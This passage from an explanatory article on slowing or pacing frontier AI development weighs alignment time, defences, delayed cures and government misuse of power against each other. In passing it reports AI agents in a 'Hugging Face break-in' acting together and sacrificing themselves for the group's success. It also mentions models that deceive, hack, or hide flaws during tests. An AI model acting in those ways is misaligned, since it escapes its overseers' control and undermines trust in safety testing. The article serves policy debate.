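Their objection about military work is harder to answer. In May, the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to see. The Fudan University researchers also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to distrust a promise of restraint from a company doing such work. They might insist that any limits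 also cover military and intelligence projects, but both governments would probably be very reluctant to open those to inspection.

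## What a slowdown could gain and what it could cost

Governments have little reason to limit AI development, at home or by treaty, unless the extra time would make AI safer. The time would not help if companies just did the same work more slowly, because they would face the same dangers later, no better prepared. Carlsmith lists restraint as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. Restraint mostly gives people time to work on the other two.

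### Amodei's case for slowing now

In 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive, manipulate or hack. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

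Today's models show these behaviours, so researchers can observe failures and test fixes. Amodei writes that agents in the Hugging Face break-in sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Nobody could have studied that in a 2023 model. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

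The same reasoning could justify waiting again, because each year's models will be better subjects for research than the previous year's. The argument only works if one also judges that the danger is now growing faster than the value of waiting.

It also applies mainly to alignment. In 2023, governments could have trained inspectors, started work on monitoring chips or prepared for engineered diseases, none of which required a model capable of deception. Even now, barely 50 people work on technical verification, by IFP's count, so an earlier start might have helped a lot.

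### Whether a year or two would be enough

Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. He doesn't think researchers, even with help from AI systems, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

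In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI companies have no good alternative to eventually letting AI systems take charge. Not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids this without being as bad or worse. More time for alignment research wouldn't fully address his concern, because well-aligned AI systems could still end up running the world.

Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, and that with the right choices they can make it very small. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

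Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a position somewhere in between. In a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more about whether one extra year would be enough than about its value. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that the United States could substantially reduce the risk if it used about a year of extra time wisely. How much a year would help depends largely on whether safety improves gradually. If each month of research fixes some flaws, a year helps even if some remain. But a one-year slowdown mostly postpones the outcome if alignment requires a discovery that is ten years away.

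Other people see no need to slow down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented two days before the heads of several AI companies endorsed Amodei's September essay (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, report that the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks dismiss most concerns about AI's risks as hypotheticals from ideological "doomers". But even Sacks has conceded that the hacking risks from Claude Mythos were more real. The Treasury secretary, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), objects that China wouldn't pause.

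Leicht supports pacing but argues separately against a complete pause. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, he thinks AI is going fairly well because there is no large stock of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump, several developers share the frontier, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. His critic objects that Leicht treats a pause like drawing again from the same set of possible futures. Giving up a good draw would then be foolish, but supporters of a pause want to use the time to change which futures are possible.

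### What people could do with the time

People who defend software may need only a few weeks' lead over attackers. The security company Palo Alto Networks, Mozilla and others used a private version of Mythos to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a lead of that length might have been enough.

A 60-to-90-day waiting period would be long enough for this, but only if defenders could use the new model while AI researchers could not. None of the pacing rules automatically gives defenders that access. For example, a compute limit might delay a dangerous model by three months without letting defenders use it any earlier than everyone else.

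Biological defences take much longer. Governments may need to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment, watch for new pathogens and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider perfect resilience nearly impossible. According to IFP, current models can design working viral genomes and significantly outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory protocols. Ninety extra days would do little for a country that hadn't started preparing. Most of the preparation doesn't require slower AI, so a government that isn't paying for it now might not pay for it during a slowdown either.

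A slowdown could also give political institutions more of the time they need. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a full day to say hello. Leicht points out that legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than building a new generation of models. If each generation took three months, a bill that took a year to pass would span four of them. Doubling the cycle to six months would cut that to two, but lawmakers would still be behind.

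Altman argues, in remarks quoted by Axios, that society may need enough time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wants decisions about the pace of progress to go through democratic processes. In comments reproduced by Mowshowitz, he adds that the public and policymakers can't make them without better information about what happens inside the companies. Extra months of public debate would be less useful if companies kept the most important facts secret.

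### How much AI speeds up safety research

The case for a short slowdown is stronger if AI can do a lot of safety research in that time. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter named Nick who used to think slowing down was pointless, like slightly delaying a roller coaster. Nick changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the work of the best alignment researchers he knows, and now thinks six more months might determine the outcome.

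In an Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, models improved performance on an open safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23%. This suggests that AI can already do useful safety work, but the experiment covered only one problem and two people.

That problem also had a measurable result, and AI agents can try many ideas when they can use a score to see which ones work. Progress is much harder on a flaw that nobody has noticed or that a model hides during tests. A signatory at Google DeepMind who goes by Xerxes says researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

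Somebody also has to decide which safety research is worth doing. Claude's score for choosing the next step in Anthropic's research sessions had risen to 64% by April, but that score doesn't measure how well Claude chooses projects.

If people still have to make those choices, Amdahl's law limits the benefit. Suppose running experiments takes 70% of the time in a safety project, while choosing them and judging the results takes the other 30%. If AI makes the experiments ten times as fast and people still do the rest at their old speed, then

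speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.7

Even if the experiments took no time, the project would be only 3.3 times as fast. To speed it up further, researchers would have to trust AI systems to judge safety research, including research on similar AI systems.

AI also speeds up capabilities research, where results are often easier to score. If safety and capabilities research both became 2.7 times as fast, developers would have done the same amount of safety work by the time they reached each new level of capability. A slowdown changes this balance only if it holds back capabilities research more than safety research. That is a reason to let safety staff use new models during a waiting period, despite the danger of giving safety work to a misaligned model.

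### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, when AI systems can help more. Research done late is also more likely to apply to the models that matter, because it uses models more like them. As a rough measure,

useful research gained = extra months × research speed × share that still applies

Suppose a slowdown adds six months. If it happens early, when research goes at its normal speed and half the findings still apply to later models, the gain is equivalent to 3 months of useful research. If it happens late, when research goes 2.7 times as fast and 90% of the findings still apply, the gain is about 14.6 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why timing matters.

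However, a government that waits may never slow down, or may do so too late. With the numbers above, waiting has the higher expected gain if a late slowdown has more than about a one in five chance of succeeding (3 ÷ 14.6). If governments almost always act too late, slowing down early has the higher expected gain.

A country can slow down both early and late. The AI Futures Project thinks an early slowdown would set a precedent and build skills that make a later one easier, which would raise the chance of gaining the more valuable later months. The main exception is an early slowdown that uses up so much of the American lead over China that officials won't risk another.

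### Delayed cures and lost revenue

A slowdown could also delay cures for diseases. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

For illustration, suppose a one-year slowdown delays treatments that would have saved five million lives. There are about eight billion people in the world, so on a simple count of people alive today, the slowdown would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points:

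5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.06%

Amodei and Lifland both think an extra year could reduce the risk by far more than that. Sacks and Andreessen might say it would not reduce the risk at all, in which case there would be no benefit to offset the five million deaths. A slowdown could also increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. The disagreement is mostly about whether a slowdown would work. But many people would refuse to trade nearly certain deaths for a small change in the probability of a catastrophe, regardless of how the expected death tolls compare.

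The delay to new medical treatments could be shorter than the slowdown. New drugs need clinical trials, so if promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding the next ones a year later may delay treatments only slightly. Existing models would also keep helping researchers.

Under IFP's if-then rule, companies could also put the freed compute and staff into serving customers, or into scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. More people might then benefit from AI than if companies focused on building better models. The idea appeals even to people who dislike regulation. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift more compute from research to inference, and that Sacks has argued for putting compute into great products rather than a potentially uncontrollable process.

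It replaces only some of what a slowdown would take away. A cheaper version of today's model wouldn't help a patient whose disease could be cured only with a better one, or satisfy investors who paid for rapid growth. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Companies could recover some of the lost revenue by selling the compute they no longer used for research. Anthropic, which spent most of its compute budget on research in early 2026, would have plenty to sell if customers wanted it.

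### Power over AI

A government that can slow AI development can also misuse that power. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that if civilian agencies aren't ready for a crisis, intelligence agencies or the military will take over. Those agencies might evaluate models in secret, leaving companies and the public few ways to challenge the results. Approval could depend on a company's relations with the White House as much as on the safety of its models. An executive who expected arbitrary treatment might avoid telling officials about a dangerous capability, leaving the government less time to prepare.

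Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed the statement, fears "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". A temporary limit could last for years if officials were never satisfied, or if nobody wanted to be responsible for lifting it. An expiry date would help, but companies would then know how long they had to wait before racing again.

IFP warns that automated research could concentrate power by widening the gap between a company's internal models and the ones everyone else can use. The company might gain a large economic advantage, or an advantage in hacking or persuasion. A slowdown could narrow or widen this gap. If companies had to release a model before using it for research, outsiders would not be as far behind. If officials blocked releases but allowed internal use, a few companies and perhaps the government would have the best AI to themselves.

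### What an unprepared government might do

Leicht expects politicians to adopt blunt measures if rapid progress or more dangerous incidents alarm them before anyone has designed a better method. He doubts that competition with China will stop them. He therefore argues that people who want AI to advance quickly should support pacing, since their worst case is a crackdown close to nationalisation.

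Events in June 2026 give this argument some support. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that the White House set up a voluntary process for sharing models before release, then restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models less than two weeks later. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic said the vulnerability that prompted the ban on Mythos was also present in many openly available models.

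The restrictions were crude but brief, and they covered access to models but not research inside the companies. They show that an administration opposed to regulation can change course within days, but they are weaker evidence that a government would impose a long and damaging halt on development.

IFP makes a similar argument about proposals to ban AI data centers, which would slow research but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems. An unprepared government could also do too little. Once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, or chips have left the country, officials may be unable to undo it.

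### IFP's five criteria

To prepare without paying most of these costs, IFP recommends measures that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.
4. They don't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
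5. They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

Spending on cyber and biological defences does well by these criteria, because hackers and natural pandemics are dangers anyway. Giving CAISI more staff would be useful even if progress stayed gradual, since officials need to understand AI for many other reasons. A ban on new data centers clearly fails the second criterion.

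Some of IFP's own recommendations fit the criteria less well. Tighter export controls would hold back Chinese companies however careful they were, which is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies. That would give officials much better information, but a hostile administration could misuse the access.

IFP proposes that CAISI write guidelines for a sudden jump in capabilities, covering risk thresholds, human oversight and how to move researchers and compute to other work. It doesn't expect anyone to follow them exactly. The main benefit would be getting officials and companies to think about the "day after" before it arrives.

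### Building the tools and using them

IFP recommends writing these guidelines but does not argue that the automation of AI research already justifies carrying them out. Dean Ball is unsure that a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. A reasonable chance that the tools will be useful is enough to justify preparing them, but justifying their use requires evidence that the danger is close, that the particular limit would reduce it, and that the limit would do more good than harm.

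Mowshowitz answered these questions separately. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he opposed forcing every lab to slow down because he thought it was premature and the available tools were poor. He already wanted companies to move resources into safety and governments to prepare for coordination, and he favored forcing any lab that failed safety requirements to pause until it could meet them. After the break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its problems.

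However, a government with a working system for limiting AI may be more likely to use it, including when it shouldn't. A chip registry and a team of inspectors would make it easier to carry out a careful slowdown, but also to single out one company. Someone who thinks governments are more likely to overreact than to miss a real danger could reasonably oppose building the tools at all.

Testing the tools also blurs the distinction. The AI Futures Project wants companies and the government to try out a rule that reserves a minimum share of compute, between 5% and 20%, for published safety research. It thinks this would have direct benefits and expose problems with the rules. But a company that moved 20% of its compute out of capabilities research would already be slowing down a little. Officials could instead practise verifying how companies divide their compute without enforcing any limit,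 which even opponents of a slowdown might accept.
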